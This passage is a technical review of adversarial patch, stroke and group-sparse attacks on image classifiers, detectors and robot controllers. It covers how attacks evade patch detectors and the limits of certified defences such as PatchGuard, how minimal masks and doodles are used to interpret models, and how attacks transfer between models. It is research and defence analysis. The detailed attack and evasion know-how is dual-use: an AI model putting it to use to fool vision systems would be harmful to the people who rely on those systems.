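People might overlook a small patch or overlay, software trained to find attacks might miss it, or it might fall within the maximum size a defence can handle. An attack can have one of these properties without the others, although researchers often treat area as a stand-in for all three. The first two help the attacker, while the third helps the defender.

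### Detection by software

Zhu and colleagues designed LDAP, the attack with soft-edged rectangles, to get past a patch detector. Their detector is a ResNet-18 classifier that decides whether an image contains an attack. They trained a separate detector for each attack on 500 attacked images and the 500 originals, then tested it on another 500 pairs, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

In attacks on Faster R-CNN, the patch detector was right 73.1% of the time against LDAP and 89.8% against the seven fixed patches on the limbs and abdomen. The two attacks cover almost the same share of the person (9.36% and 10.12%), so area is unlikely to explain the gap. A single central patch covers much more (18.57%), but the detector was right slightly less often against it (87.5%) than against the seven patches. In attacks on YOLOv3, the seven patches covered less of the person than the central patch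 (5.74% versus 8.17%) but were easier to detect (85.3% versus 75.0%).

Zhu and colleagues also tested LDAP's texture limit and its learned rectangles separately. The table gives the patch area as a share of the object, followed by the patch detector's accuracy:

| Attack on Faster R-CNN | People | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Central patch, no texture limit | 18.57%, 87.5% | 17.42%, 90.6% |
| Central patch, texture limit | 17.70%, 81.8% | 17.92%, 88.2% |
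| Learned rectangles, no texture limit | 9.36%, 85.3% | 4.67%, 93.1% |
| Learned rectangles, texture limit (LDAP) | 9.36%, 73.4% | 4.67%, 79.6% |

(The paper gives LDAP's figure for people as 73.1% in its main results and 73.4% in this comparison. The attack in the top row also uses a different attack loss.)

Without the texture limit, halving the area on people lowered the detector's accuracy by only two percentage points. On cars, the small rectangles were easier to detect than a central patch almost four times as large. With the texture limit, the smaller area lowered accuracy by more than eight points for both people and cars. A smaller area therefore helped LDAP avoid detection only when the attack also kept its texture close to the original. The soft edges can't explain this, because the last two rows use the same masks.

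The 85.3% figure may exaggerate how detectable small patches are without a texture limit. On people, removing the limit made the attacked images differ from the originals more than five times as much, by a measure of visual similarity. This difference was two and a half times what the central patch produced, so the attack probably changed the pixels more than it needed to. On cars, however, the small rectangles changed the image slightly less than the central patch did, and the detector still caught them more often.

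A real defender may not have 500 examples of an attack to train on, which would make detection harder than in this test. Attacks made up half the images here, but they would be much rarer in practice. If errors were equally common on clean and attacked images, a detector with 73% accuracy would wrongly flag 27% of clean images. Even one with 90% accuracy would flag 10%, which is too many for most uses.

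### Spreading the change more thinly

A larger patch can be less visible than a small one because the attacker can change each pixel less. In the linear model from the first section, changing n values by ε each moves the output in proportion to n × ε. A patch with seven times as many pixels therefore needs only a seventh of the change per pixel, for example 0.1 instead of 0.7, to have the same effect. The sum of the changes stays the same and their L2 norm falls by a factor of 2.6, so the patch that covers more pixels is the smaller attack when measured by L2 norm.

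In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) found much the same trade-off in a real network. Their attack uses a square patch to make a classifier give a chosen label. It places the patch in an area the classifier relies on heavily and where neighbouring pixels already vary a lot, since people are less likely to notice changes in textured areas. It starts from the original pixels and scales each pixel's three colour channels by the same factor, which changes the brightness but not the hue. The changes are larger where the surroundings vary more.

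The table shows results for patches of different sizes. The visual difference is the LPIPS score, which compares the features a neural network extracts from two images. A score of 0 means no difference.

| Share of image | Success | Difference inside the patch | Difference over the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72.2% | 0.413 | 0.014 |
| 4% | 90.7% | 0.308 | 0.014 |
| 8% | 97.3% | 0.183 | 0.012 |
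| 12% | 99.0% | 0.126 | 0.011 |
| 14% | 99.4% | 0.070 | 0.010 |

As the patch area grew sevenfold, the difference inside the patch fell to about a sixth of its initial value, while the difference over the whole image changed little. The larger patches also succeeded more often, so an area penalty would have made this attack weaker and more visible. The difference inside the patch fell more steeply between 12% and 14% than elsewhere, possibly because the settings differed, but the trend is clear without that drop.

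A large area allows a patch to be faint but doesn't guarantee it. When Dutta and Zhang replaced their update rule with the standard Adam optimiser, a patch covering 14% of the image had an internal difference of 0.662, compared with 0.413 for their 2% patch. The penalty on visible changes mattered far less than the update rule. Raising its weight from 0 to 10 only lowered the difference from 0.111 to 0.108.

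Dutta and Zhang also tested whether people notice the patches. They showed attacked images paired with their originals to 28 people with a background in machine learning. The participants identified the attacked image in 4.2% of pairs for IAP and 94.5% for a rival attack that limits each colour value's change to 16 of 255 levels. Limiting both area and strength therefore isn't enough to hide a patch from people who are looking for one. The study used only one patch size, so the evidence that larger patches are less visible comes only from LPIPS and similar measures.

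Dutta and Zhang also tested the faint patches against six software defences that look for patches or try to repair the image. Depending on the defence, IAP still produced the target label in 79% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 47% for the original patch design of Brown and colleagues. Every attack in the main comparison used a patch covering 14% of the image, so IAP's advantage did not come from a smaller area. Many such defences search for a region that stands out, and IAP patches often do not stand out.

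Fendley and colleagues had explored the exchange between area and intensity in 2020 with semi-transparent patches. Their mask takes values between 0 and 1, and they optimise it together with the patch's content. They define a patch's obtrusiveness as

(sum of the mask values) / (height × width of the patch)

and add the square of this number, times a weight, to the attack loss. The partial transparency that spoils a mask meant for opaque material is deliberate here, since an attacker can print semi-transparent patterns.

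Fendley and colleagues compared large, faint patches with small, opaque ones of equal obtrusiveness, and the large ones generally succeeded more often. The printed formula doesn't allow this comparison, because it gives every opaque patch a score of 1 whatever its size. The comparison works if both sums are divided by the same area, such as that of the image. A patch that covers 20% of the image at an average opacity of 0.25 then matches an opaque patch covering 5%. Obtrusiveness defined this way is the same as the L1 area penalty. It treats area and opacity as interchangeable, though people may not perceive them that way. Fendley and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tied the measure to human perception, and describe it as roughly how much of the scene the patch hides.

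### Defences with a maximum patch size

Some defences guarantee protection up to a certain patch size. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple white-box attacks easily broke most existing defences, and introduced the first certified defence against patches. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the prediction for a given image. Its certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which the proof holds.

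PatchGuard, the defence of Xiang and colleagues, assumes that all the changed pixels lie in one connected region and that the defender knows an upper limit on its size. It uses a network whose local features each draw on a small part of the image, such as 17 by 17 pixels, instead of the 483 by 483 pixels of ResNet-50. A square patch with sides of p pixels can then affect a block of features at most

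w = (p + r − 1) / s, rounded up

features wide, where r is the width of the region each feature draws on and s is the distance between neighbouring regions. Suppose r is 17, s is 8, and the image is 224 pixels wide, which gives 26 by 26 features. A patch covering 2% of the image is about 32 pixels wide and can affect a block of 6 by 6, or 36 of the 676 features. For patches covering 1% and 3%, the numbers are 25 and 49.

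Each feature contributes evidence for each label. For each label, PatchGuard finds the w by w block of features with the most evidence for that label, removes it, and adds up the rest. It then predicts the label with the highest remaining total. An attacker's false evidence is therefore either strong enough to be removed or too weak to change the result.

To see how the proof works, suppose a clean image has 100 units of evidence for "helicopter" and 40 for "aeroplane", and no block contains more than 15 of the helicopter units. A patch can erase at most 15 units, and PatchGuard may then remove another 15 by mistake, which leaves at least 70. The total for "aeroplane" cannot exceed 40, because PatchGuard removes any block with a lot of false evidence, so the prediction is safe. A defender who assumes a larger patch must use larger blocks. If one block could hold 35 helicopter units, only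 30 might remain, fewer than the 40 for "aeroplane", and the proof could fail.

Certified accuracy accordingly falls as the assumed patch grows. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CertMask*, give these figures for ImageNet, with a vision transformer as the classifier in the last two rows:

| Defence | Patch covers 1% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| PatchCleanser | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
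| CertMask | 77.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% |

PatchCleanser covers parts of the image in two rounds and compares the labels the classifier returns. CertMask needs only one round. It classifies one copy of the image for each cover, and arranges the covers so that any patch lies completely under six of them. If the labels disagree, CertMask returns the one that appears exactly six times, because the six copies with the patch covered should be classified correctly.

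As Lyu and colleagues describe it, CertMask's rule does not seem to guarantee the right answer. If one of the copies where the patch remains visible still gets the true label, that label appears seven times. The rule then falls back on the most common label, which may be wrong. The PatchCleanser row is therefore the safer guide to what a defence can certify.

Certified defences lose more certified accuracy when patches are much larger. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compares three such defences on CIFAR-100. With patches 32 pixels wide, each kept about 95% of the certified accuracy it had at 16 pixels. At 112 pixels, half the width of a 224-pixel image, they kept between 45% and 63%.

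### Why scattered pieces escape the guarantee

A guarantee for one patch covering 2% of the image doesn't extend to several pieces with the same total area. In the PatchGuard example, a solid patch of about 1,000 pixels affects at most 36 features, and PatchGuard removes just one block of 36 features for each label. But a single changed pixel can affect a block of 3 by 3 features, so ten pixels far apart can affect 90. A horizontal stroke of 24 by 2 pixels can affect 15 features, so 21 strokes covering 2% of the image could affect up to 315, almost half of the total.

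A defender can extend the guarantee to several patches by covering several places at once. *PatchCleanser* (2021) uses every possible combination of covers. Against two patches that each took up 1% of the image, it certified 89.2% of 500 images from ImageNette, a ten-label subset of ImageNet. It certified a higher percentage against one patch that took up 2%.

The number of combinations to check rises quickly with the number of pieces. With 36 possible covers, there are 630 pairs but more than five billion sets of 21. Using 21 covers at once would also hide most of the picture.

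Gupta and colleagues tested STROKE, their black-box attack with many thin rectangles, on a network protected by PatchGuard. At a nominal area of 2% and with up to 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 55.2% of images, compared with 98.4% on an undefended ResNet-50. The average number of queries rose from 796 to 4,817, mainly because each failure counts as 10,000. Successful attacks took roughly 600 queries on average in both cases, so the attack tended to succeed early if it succeeded at all.

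This result is weak evidence against the guarantee. At 2%, PatchGuard certifies 26.0% of ImageNet images and correctly classifies 54.6%, so the proof covers only about 48% of the images it classifies correctly. Even a single patch could succeed on the other 52% without contradicting the proof. STROKE's 55.2% success rate is barely higher, and the difference is within the margin of error of about four percentage points for 500 test images. Gupta and colleagues also don't state what patch size they set PatchGuard to handle, and STROKE's marks may have exceeded the nominal 2% on the hardest images. A clearer test would count how many certified images STROKE causes PatchGuard to misclassify.

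Gupta and colleagues also attacked two ResNet-50 models trained to resist faint changes across the whole image. STROKE succeeded on every image. It needed an average of 381 queries against one model and 243 against the other, fewer than against the undefended model. Training against faint, widespread changes did not protect these models from strong changes in a small area.

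## Whether small, simple attacks help explain the model

Attackers usually want small marks to avoid notice, but some researchers want them as evidence about the model. They argue that a mark covering 1% of a picture can't hide most of the object, so if it still changes the label, its position and shape may show what the model relies on.

The weakest conclusion a small, simple attack can support is that the model depends on a certain part of one picture. A stronger conclusion is a rule in words that names a kind of mark and the error it causes, such as "three small circles make the classifier label a helicopter an airplane". A rule is most useful if it also predicts errors on pictures that weren't used to find it.

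Even the modest conclusion needs care, because a mark can add evidence as well as hide it. Brown and colleagues trained their sticker to produce the label "toaster" wherever it is placed in the scene, so we can't tell from its position how the classifier recognises a banana. A black stroke may hide evidence or add it, since it covers some pixels and also adds new edges.

### Hiding as little as possible

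Researchers who explain models use almost the same optimisation as attackers who penalise area. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest part of a picture whose removal makes the classifier's score for a label collapse. With M equal to 1 where they remove the picture and 0 where they keep it, they

minimise over M: f(x with M removed) + λ‖M‖₁, with every entry between 0 and 1

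where f is the score for the label. They call this the deletion game. In the preservation game, the search looks for the smallest part of the picture that keeps the score high when everything else is gone.

The preservation and deletion games can give different results. If a classifier recognises a bicycle from either wheel, one visible wheel is enough to preserve the label, but a deletion mask has to hide both. An attack that works by covering the object resembles the deletion game, so it needs a lot of area when the picture contains the same evidence twice. If a tiny mark fools the classifier on such a picture, the mark probably does more than hide evidence.

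An attacker chooses replacement pixels that do damage, whereas Fong and Vedaldi want replacements as neutral as possible. They tried a constant colour, random noise and heavy blur, and used blur for most of their results. For a photograph of a Pekinese dog, the mask covered only the face, and for a truck it covered the upper half.

They also checked the truck mask by blurring plain boxes in the image. Blurring a box in the area the mask marked lowered the truck score substantially. Blurring a box over the rear bumper, which a different explanation method had highlighted, raised the score from 0.717 to 0.850. The check is useful because a plain box has no optimised outline that could fool the network by itself.

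Without further restrictions, the search often found artefacts, patterns that disturb the network but rarely occur in real photographs. In one picture, the mask formed elaborate swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it formed sharp shapes in the sky and left the object, a pole, in place. Constant colours and noise produced artefacts more easily than blur because they create sharp contrasts.

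These artefacts are a serious problem for the argument from smallness. An area penalty favours whatever change needs the fewest pixels, and triggering an artefact may take fewer pixels than removing the evidence. Reducing the area can therefore make a mark less informative about how the model handles ordinary pictures. Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge that artefacts reveal something about the model, but they wanted to explain its behaviour under normal conditions.

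They used two remedies. First, they shifted the mask at random by up to three pixels during the search, so that the result couldn't depend on exact alignment. Second, they kept the mask simple by optimising a coarse grid of 28 by 28 values, enlarging it eightfold, and penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring values.

*Adversarial Doodles* has similar safeguards, since its strokes are smooth curves that must work under random transformations. But the strokes are black, and Fong and Vedaldi found that replacing part of an image with a sharp-edged area of constant colour was especially likely to produce artefacts.

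### Fixed areas instead of a penalty

Two years later, the same group abandoned the area penalty. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) object that the model's score, the mask's area and the mask's smoothness have no common unit. Different penalty weights give different masks, and nothing determines which mask is the right explanation. The weight λ is hard to tune, and even a well-tuned value has no clear meaning.

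"Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks" fixes the area and searches for the mask of that size with the greatest effect on the score. Repeating this for several areas shows how the effect grows. The mask with the smallest area at which the score reaches a chosen threshold is called an extremal perturbation. In the main experiments, the mask marks the part of the picture that stays sharp, and the threshold is the model's score on the whole picture.

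To enforce the area, they sort the mask's values from lowest to highest and compare them with a list that has the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. Take the six-pixel mask from the earlier example, with values 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, and suppose the target is three pixels:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
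| Sorted mask | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The penalty is 0.88. It reaches zero only when exactly three entries are 1 and the others are 0, so it also removes half-transparent pixels. For example, six entries of 0.5 have the right sum, 3, but their penalty is 1.5. The formula still has a weight, but Fong and colleagues make it as large as the computation allows, so it no longer sets a trade-off between area and effect.

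For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the picture sharp and blurring the rest gave a higher "porcupine" score than leaving the whole picture sharp. Blurring the most important 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. These masks also need careful interpretation, because the first result could mean either that the rest of the photograph counted against "porcupine" or that the blurred surroundings themselves raised the score.

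By definition, no smaller mask in the permitted family reaches the threshold. In practice, Fong and colleagues search by gradient descent, which can miss a better mask, and they generally try only six areas: 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If 10% fails and 20% works, the true minimum could be anywhere in between.

The same approach would suit doodles. A researcher could fix the total ink at several levels and run the search from many starting points. If the strokes repeatedly landed on the same part of the object, that would be much better evidence of what matters to the model than one small doodle. But the search might well give many different answers, since McCoyd and colleagues found that a small patch worked in dozens of positions, on average, on each digit they could attack.

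### How well group-sparse attacks match heatmaps

Research on group-sparse attacks, which change pixels in blocks, offers measurements of location. The usual method compares the attack with a heatmap of the parts of the picture that matter to the model. Xu and colleagues introduced this overlap score for StrAttack:

overlap = ‖change inside the highlighted pixels‖₂ / ‖whole change‖₂

The overlap score is 1 if the attack changes only highlighted pixels and 0 if it changes none of them. One heatmap is the class activation map, which combines the outputs of a network's last convolutional layer to show which regions of an image support a label. Across 500 ImageNet examples, the score averaged 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which has no group penalty.

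The square of the score is the share of the squared change that lies inside the highlighted region, so these averages correspond to roughly 59% and 42%. A given score means less when the region is larger, because a change spread evenly over the picture scores the square root of the fraction that is highlighted. Such a change would also get 0.65 if the region covered 42% of the picture. The difference between the two attacks is more informative than either score alone, and it suggests that StrAttack concentrates its changes on the regions the classifier uses.

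The second heatmap, the adversarial saliency map, gives each pixel a value, which is high if a small change to that pixel would raise the target label's score and lower the true label's. Xu and colleagues concede that StrAttack's improvement on this measure does not look significant, but they stress that the attack changes far fewer pixels.

Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2025), in *GSE*, used the saliency map to compare their own group-sparse attack with five others. They selected the highest-ranked pixels at several cut-offs, from the top half to the top tenth. They report that GSE's changes overlapped with these pixels more than those of the other group-sparse attacks did, especially when few pixels were selected. Two attacks that change scattered pixels overlapped less than all the group-sparse ones. The paper plots these results but doesn't list the values. For comparison, an evenly spread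 change would score 0.71 with the top half selected and 0.32 with the top tenth.

Some of this overlap is expected, because the saliency map comes from the gradients of the model's scores and GSE follows gradients of the same model. A high overlap score therefore partly measures how closely the attack followed those gradients. *Sparse-RS*, one of the two scattered attacks, uses no gradients, so there is less reason to expect it to match the map.

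Gradients are also a poor guide to which pixels are worth changing strongly, as the ImageNet tests in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* showed. A better test of location would be to blur the region that the attack changed, blur other regions of equal size, and compare the effects on the true label's score.

The shape of the changed region is even harder to interpret, because it depends partly on the attack's settings. GSE begins with a phase that makes changes cheaper near pixels it has already changed. When Sadiku and colleagues varied the length of this phase on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they got these averages:

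| Steps in the first phase | Success | Pixels changed | Separate pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1,260 | 16.3 |
| 50 | 100% | 1,558 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 100% | 1,433 | 4.4 |

The classifier was the same each time, so the drop from 16 pieces to 4 was due to a change in the search. Anyone interpreting an attack's shape should first check that it persists when the search settings change.

Group-sparse attacks aren't always small. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, GSE changed an average of 12,014 pixels, or 13.4% of the picture, in about 15 pieces, and few people could turn such a pattern into a rule about how the model behaves.

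Xu and colleagues describe examples that fit the idea that an attack both hides and adds evidence. To get a handwritten 4 classified as a 3, StrAttack mainly changed pixels that belong to the shape of a 3. To get an ostrich classified as a unicycle, it changed a region resembling a unicycle's frame. In pictures containing objects of both the true and target labels, it weakened the first object and strengthened the second. Xu and colleagues do not count how often such patterns appear.

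### Meaningful changes on robust models

When an attack targets an ordinary model, the pixels it changes often mean little to people. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, which introduced ATOS, describes a vision transformer that labels a chickadee a vacuum cleaner after an attack whose changes lie only partly on the bird. The paper attributes this to the model's reliance on "non-robust features", noise-like patterns that help it classify pictures but that small changes easily disrupt.

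The paper then turns to two models built to resist attacks. Under a standard set of faint attacks, one still labels 58% of ImageNet pictures correctly and the other 60%. The paper reports that, on these models, ATOS replaces key regions of the original object with recognisable features of another. It calls the results counterfactual explanations, meaning pictures as close as possible to the original that the model labels differently. For one picture, the attack led both models to label it "snail", but it changed the picture differently for each.

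The paper judges these changes by eye, on two randomly chosen pictures. It finds ATOS's changes consistently meaningful, StrAttack's meaningful only sometimes, and FWnucl's noise-like. GSE's changes were more meaningful than StrAttack's, but GSE sometimes failed. A stronger test would be to ask people who don't know the model's answer what they see in the changed region, and count how many give the same label as the model.

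A counterfactual also explains something different from a deletion mask. Adding a shell may be enough to make a model classify an image as a snail, but that doesn't show what made it recognise the original animal. An explanation of a robust model may not apply to an ordinary one, since the two can rely on different features.

These more meaningful changes probably also cover a larger area. GSE changed an average of 1,629 pixels on an ordinary ResNet-50, but 14,246 on one trained to resist attacks. So if robust models give the clearest explanations, those explanations cover more of the image than the ones from ordinary models.

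### Three circles on a helicopter

The doodles go further than the heatmap studies because they led to rules that a person can follow. Nara and Matsui looked at doodles that people had successfully copied by hand, put the pattern into words, and drew fresh strokes on other pictures of the same category. They give three examples for ResNet-50:

| Picture | Mark | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | Three small circles | Airplane |
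| Leopard | One curve on the body | Mayfly |
| Wrench | One line | Umbrella |

(The paper once gives "airplane" as the new label for leopards, but its figure and the rest of its text have "mayfly".)

The new drawings were made freehand, not copied from optimised strokes, so an exact arrangement of pixels can't explain their success. The classifier made the same error on several pictures, which is good evidence that the weakness extends beyond one photograph.

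Nara and Matsui present selected examples and give no success rate, so their evidence does not show how reliable the rules are. A rule that worked on only three helicopters out of twenty would still produce three convincing pictures.

The rule "one curve on the leopard's body" also fits a huge number of drawings, and some may work while others may not. If the person drawing can see the classifier's output and try again, the rule may seem more reliable than it is.

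The paper also doesn't compare the circles with other marks. The original attacks accepted any wrong label, and the researchers noticed afterwards which one resulted. Perhaps the classifier tends to label any disturbed helicopter picture "airplane". Three squares, or a single scribble with the same amount of ink, might then work as well as three circles. The circles would be enough to cause the error, but their number and shape would not help explain it.

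### Heatmaps of copied doodles

Nara and Matsui also used Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that uses gradients to estimate which regions support a label, to study why some hand copies fail. In their examples, the heatmaps highlighted roughly the same area when both the computer's doodle and the copy fooled ResNet-50, but the highlighted area moved when only the computer's doodle worked. They say this shift occurred in many of the failures but give no count.

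Part of this difference may arise because the two heatmaps are for different labels. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap for a particular label, usually the one the model predicts. When a copy fails, the model predicts the true label for the copy and a wrong label for the computer's doodle, so the heatmaps could differ even if the model responded to the two drawings in nearly the same way. Computing both heatmaps for the same label would remove this problem.

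Nara and Matsui explain one example more fully. In a photograph of a crab, the classifier first focused on the crab's lower left part. When the doodle covered that part, the focus moved to one of the crab's legs and the classifier's answer changed to "ant". Nara and Matsui suggest that the leg looks like an ant's.

This account is plausible, and it makes predictions that nobody seems to have tested. If the doodle works by hiding the lower left part, blurring that part without adding any strokes should also produce "ant". If the leg supplies the evidence for the new label, hiding the leg as well should make "ant" less likely. If blurring has no effect, the edges the doodle adds probably matter more than the pixels it covers.

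### What makes an attack explainable

Nara and Matsui limit both the shape and the area of their marks. Without a run that leaves out the area term, readers can't tell whether the rules came from small marks or from simple ones.

Other attacks suggest that simplicity matters more than small area. Fifty scattered pixels can fool an ordinary ResNet-50, but nobody could summarise them in a sentence. Three curves are easy to describe, even if they are somewhat longer than necessary.

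A small area isn't essential either. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries Are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2022) use larger patches with recognisable content. If a patch that resembles a familiar object causes a particular error, this suggests that the model associates the object with the wrong label. The researchers can then test the association with "copy-paste" attacks, which Nara and Matsui describe as pasting one natural image into another to cause a misclassification. Nara and Matsui consider this work the closest to their own in its goal.

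The copy-paste test is valuable because it uses an ordinary photograph of the suspected object, which was not optimised against the model. If the photograph causes the predicted error, hidden pixel patterns in the original patch can't be responsible. Drawing fresh circles on new helicopters is a similar test that uses a verbal description instead of a photograph. Both tests work only if people can recognise and reproduce the content of the attack. Patch size matters mainly because the original object must remain visible.

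Fong and Vedaldi provide a way to score such tests. They define an explanation as a rule that predicts the model's output for certain inputs, and measure its faithfulness by how often the prediction is wrong. For the helicopter rule, this would be the share of new helicopter pictures with three circles that the classifier does *not* label "airplane". They also want rules to be simple and informative. The rule "some mark on some helicopter causes an error" would almost never be wrong, but it gives very little information.

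A fair test of the doodle rules would start by fixing their wording, including the size and position of the marks. People who can't see the classifier's answers would then draw the marks on new pictures, with other marks that use the same amount of ink as controls. Suppose the classifier answered "airplane" for 24 of 40 helicopters with three circles drawn on them, and for 8 of another 40 with three squares. The difference would be 40 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10, which would be strong evidence that the circles matter.

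To separate the effect of area from that of shape, researchers could generate doodles with and without the area penalty, then have people write rules from each set without knowing which set they were given. If both sets of rules predicted new errors equally well, the penalty would have made the doodles smaller but no more informative.

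## Whether small attacks work on other models, in human hands and through cameras

A minimal mark may fool one model only because that model's decision boundary happens to run close to the picture. A second model with a different boundary would then give the right label. *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attributes the poor transfer of earlier attacks that change few pixels to this kind of overfitting. But a mark as simple as three circles has few details that an optimiser can tune to one model. If it works by covering or imitating a feature that most models use, it should fool most of them.

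Gupta and colleagues attacked four more classifiers with STROKE and fooled them on 98.4% to 100% of images. They searched for new strokes against each classifier, so these results don't show whether strokes made for one model also fool another. Gupta and colleagues suggested that small strokes expose a shared weakness, but each classifier may have had its own.

### How much a minimal mark has to spare

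An attacker who uses the smallest mark that works leaves almost no margin for a change of model or position. In the earlier example, a classifier's log-odds for the true label start at 4.6 and fall by 2 with each percent of the image covered. If there are only two labels, the smallest successful mark covers just over 2.3% of the image. If a second classifier's log-odds also start at 4.6 but fall by only 1.6 per percent, the same mark leaves it about 70% confident in the true label. A slightly misplaced copy that loses a tenth of its effect fails even on the first classifier. A 3% mark would fool both classifiers, and would still fool the first after losing a tenth of its effect.

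A drawback of keeping the smallest successful doodle is that the search does not favour doodles that would also fool another classifier. The check under random transformations gives each saved doodle some tolerance to misplacement, but it uses only the classifier under attack.

Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training*, report figures that fit this account. One of the attacks they tested, GreedyFool, changes scattered pixels and has a setting for how far the wrong label's score must lead the true label's. They ran it with the default lead and with a lead of 15, and tested the results on three other classifiers:

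| Source model | Lead | Pixels changed | Success on source | Average success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | default | 0.11% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Inception-V3 | 15 | 0.67% | 100% | 17.8% |
| ResNet-50 | default | 0.22% | 100% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 15 | 0.75% | 100% | 34.4% |

The extra pixels don't help the attack on the source model, but they raise its success rate on the other models six- to eightfold. The larger lead increases both the area and the source model's confidence in the wrong label, so we can't tell from the table which of the two helps the attack transfer.

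### Doodles copied by hand

Nara and Matsui asked 20 people, aged 32 to 68, to copy the computer's doodles. Each person received a different set of images, looked at the computer's version on a screen, and drew black strokes on the original image freehand. They used their own devices, and 11 of them drew in Microsoft Paint. The test included only doodles that had already fooled the classifier:

| Classifier | Curves | Computer's doodle worked | Copy also worked | Share |
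|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 | 52 | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 | 208 | 84% |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 53 | 35 | 66% |
| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 171 | 131 | 77% |

Most copies worked, even though the search had tried to make the marks as small as possible. Much of this success came from random transformation training. When Nara and Matsui left it out, the computer's doodles still succeeded about as often, but far fewer of the copies worked.

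We can't tell from the experiment whether small doodles are easier or harder to copy than large ones. A person has less to get wrong when copying a short curve, but each error may be more likely to make the attack fail. The copying was also entirely digital, so no pen, paper or camera altered the strokes. Nara and Matsui knew of no experiment that had used hand-drawn strokes on physical objects.

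### The same doodles on another classifier

Nara and Matsui then tested whether copies that fooled one classifier also fooled the other. They left out images that the second classifier got wrong without a doodle. The scores below are the share of the remaining images on which the copy worked:

| Made for | Tested on | Curves | Without random transformations | With random transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
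| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| ViT-B/32 | ResNet-50 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| ViT-B/32 | ResNet-50 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Every score is below 0.3, and Nara and Matsui conclude that the doodles are not transferable. They attacked 400 photographs with three curves on ResNet-50. For 208 of these, a copy with the curves fooled ResNet-50, and at most 50 of those copies also fooled ViT-B/32. This is evidence against the idea that a simple shape must rely on features all models share. The rules stated in words, such as the one about three circles on a helicopter, come from ResNet-50 alone, and these scores give little reason to expect them to hold for ViT-B/32.

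Random transformations raised all four scores, although they move only the doodle and don't involve a second model. A doodle that has to work after small shifts can't depend on an exact alignment with the pixels, and such alignments probably differ between models. The one-curve scores come from few images. At most 52 copies were eligible for the score of 0.27, so its standard error is about six percentage points, and at most 35 for the score of 0.17.

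Three curves transferred no better than one in the main direction, but extra ink may still help, because a single curve succeeds only on the images that are easiest to disturb, and those may be fragile for both classifiers. The test also has no control with random curves of the same length, so some of the apparent transfer may come from images that ViT-B/32 would mislabel after any scribble.

### Related models and larger patches

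Attacks tend to transfer better between similar models. Gupta and colleagues report that STROKE's marks transfer moderately well between related convolutional networks, and less well between convolutional networks and transformers. They count any change in the second model's label as transfer, even if that label was already wrong, so their test is looser than Nara and Matsui's.

In October 2026, *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* tested whether patches work better on the robot controller OpenVLA when they are made on a related model. Patches made on the vision-language model OpenVLA descends from reduced its task success to 33–41%, depending on the attack's objective. Patches made on a model with the same language component but a different image encoder left it at 44–45%. Patches made on a model that shared neither component did little more than random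 ones. These results support the idea of shared features, but only for models that share parts or ancestry.

A patch that works on one model can fail on another built for the same job. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained a patch on one segmentation network and lowered its accuracy score from 0.90 to 0.79. The other networks did about as well with this patch as with a random one. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that infrared patches transferred partly between image encoders of the same general type, with much lower success for several pairs.

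*When Robots Obey the Patch* provides the clearest test of area. It varied the size of a patch used against a robot controller the patch was not made for, and found that larger patches consistently did more damage. The paper concludes that larger patches mainly amplify the effect rather than change how the attack works. *OmniPatch* (2026) also found that larger patches did more damage across convolutional and transformer segmentation networks, and attributed this to their greater coverage.

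A patch's shape may matter as well. *CAAP* (2026) attacked seven palmprint recognition models, each with patches made on the other six. Its cross-shaped version was the strongest method on six of the seven.

### Training a generator to choose the pixels

Attacks such as GreedyFool search separately for each image. He, Wang and colleagues instead trained a generator, a network that takes any image and returns the pixels to change and their new colours. Their attack, TSAA, penalises the number of changed pixels with an L1 norm. Because the same network weights must work for all images, it should be harder for the attack to exploit quirks of a single image.

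Ming and colleagues added group structure to this generator. During training, each step works as follows:

1. **Rank the squares.** The method divides the image into squares of 8 by 8 pixels for ResNet-50, or 13 by 13 for Inception-V3. It computes a heatmap of what matters to the source model, takes the heatmap's L2 norm in each square, and selects the top 60% of squares.
2. **Choose pixels.** The generator gives every pixel a position value. The method sets values outside the selected squares to 0 and rounds the others to 0 or 1. It leaves a random share of the values unrounded so that gradients can reach the generator.
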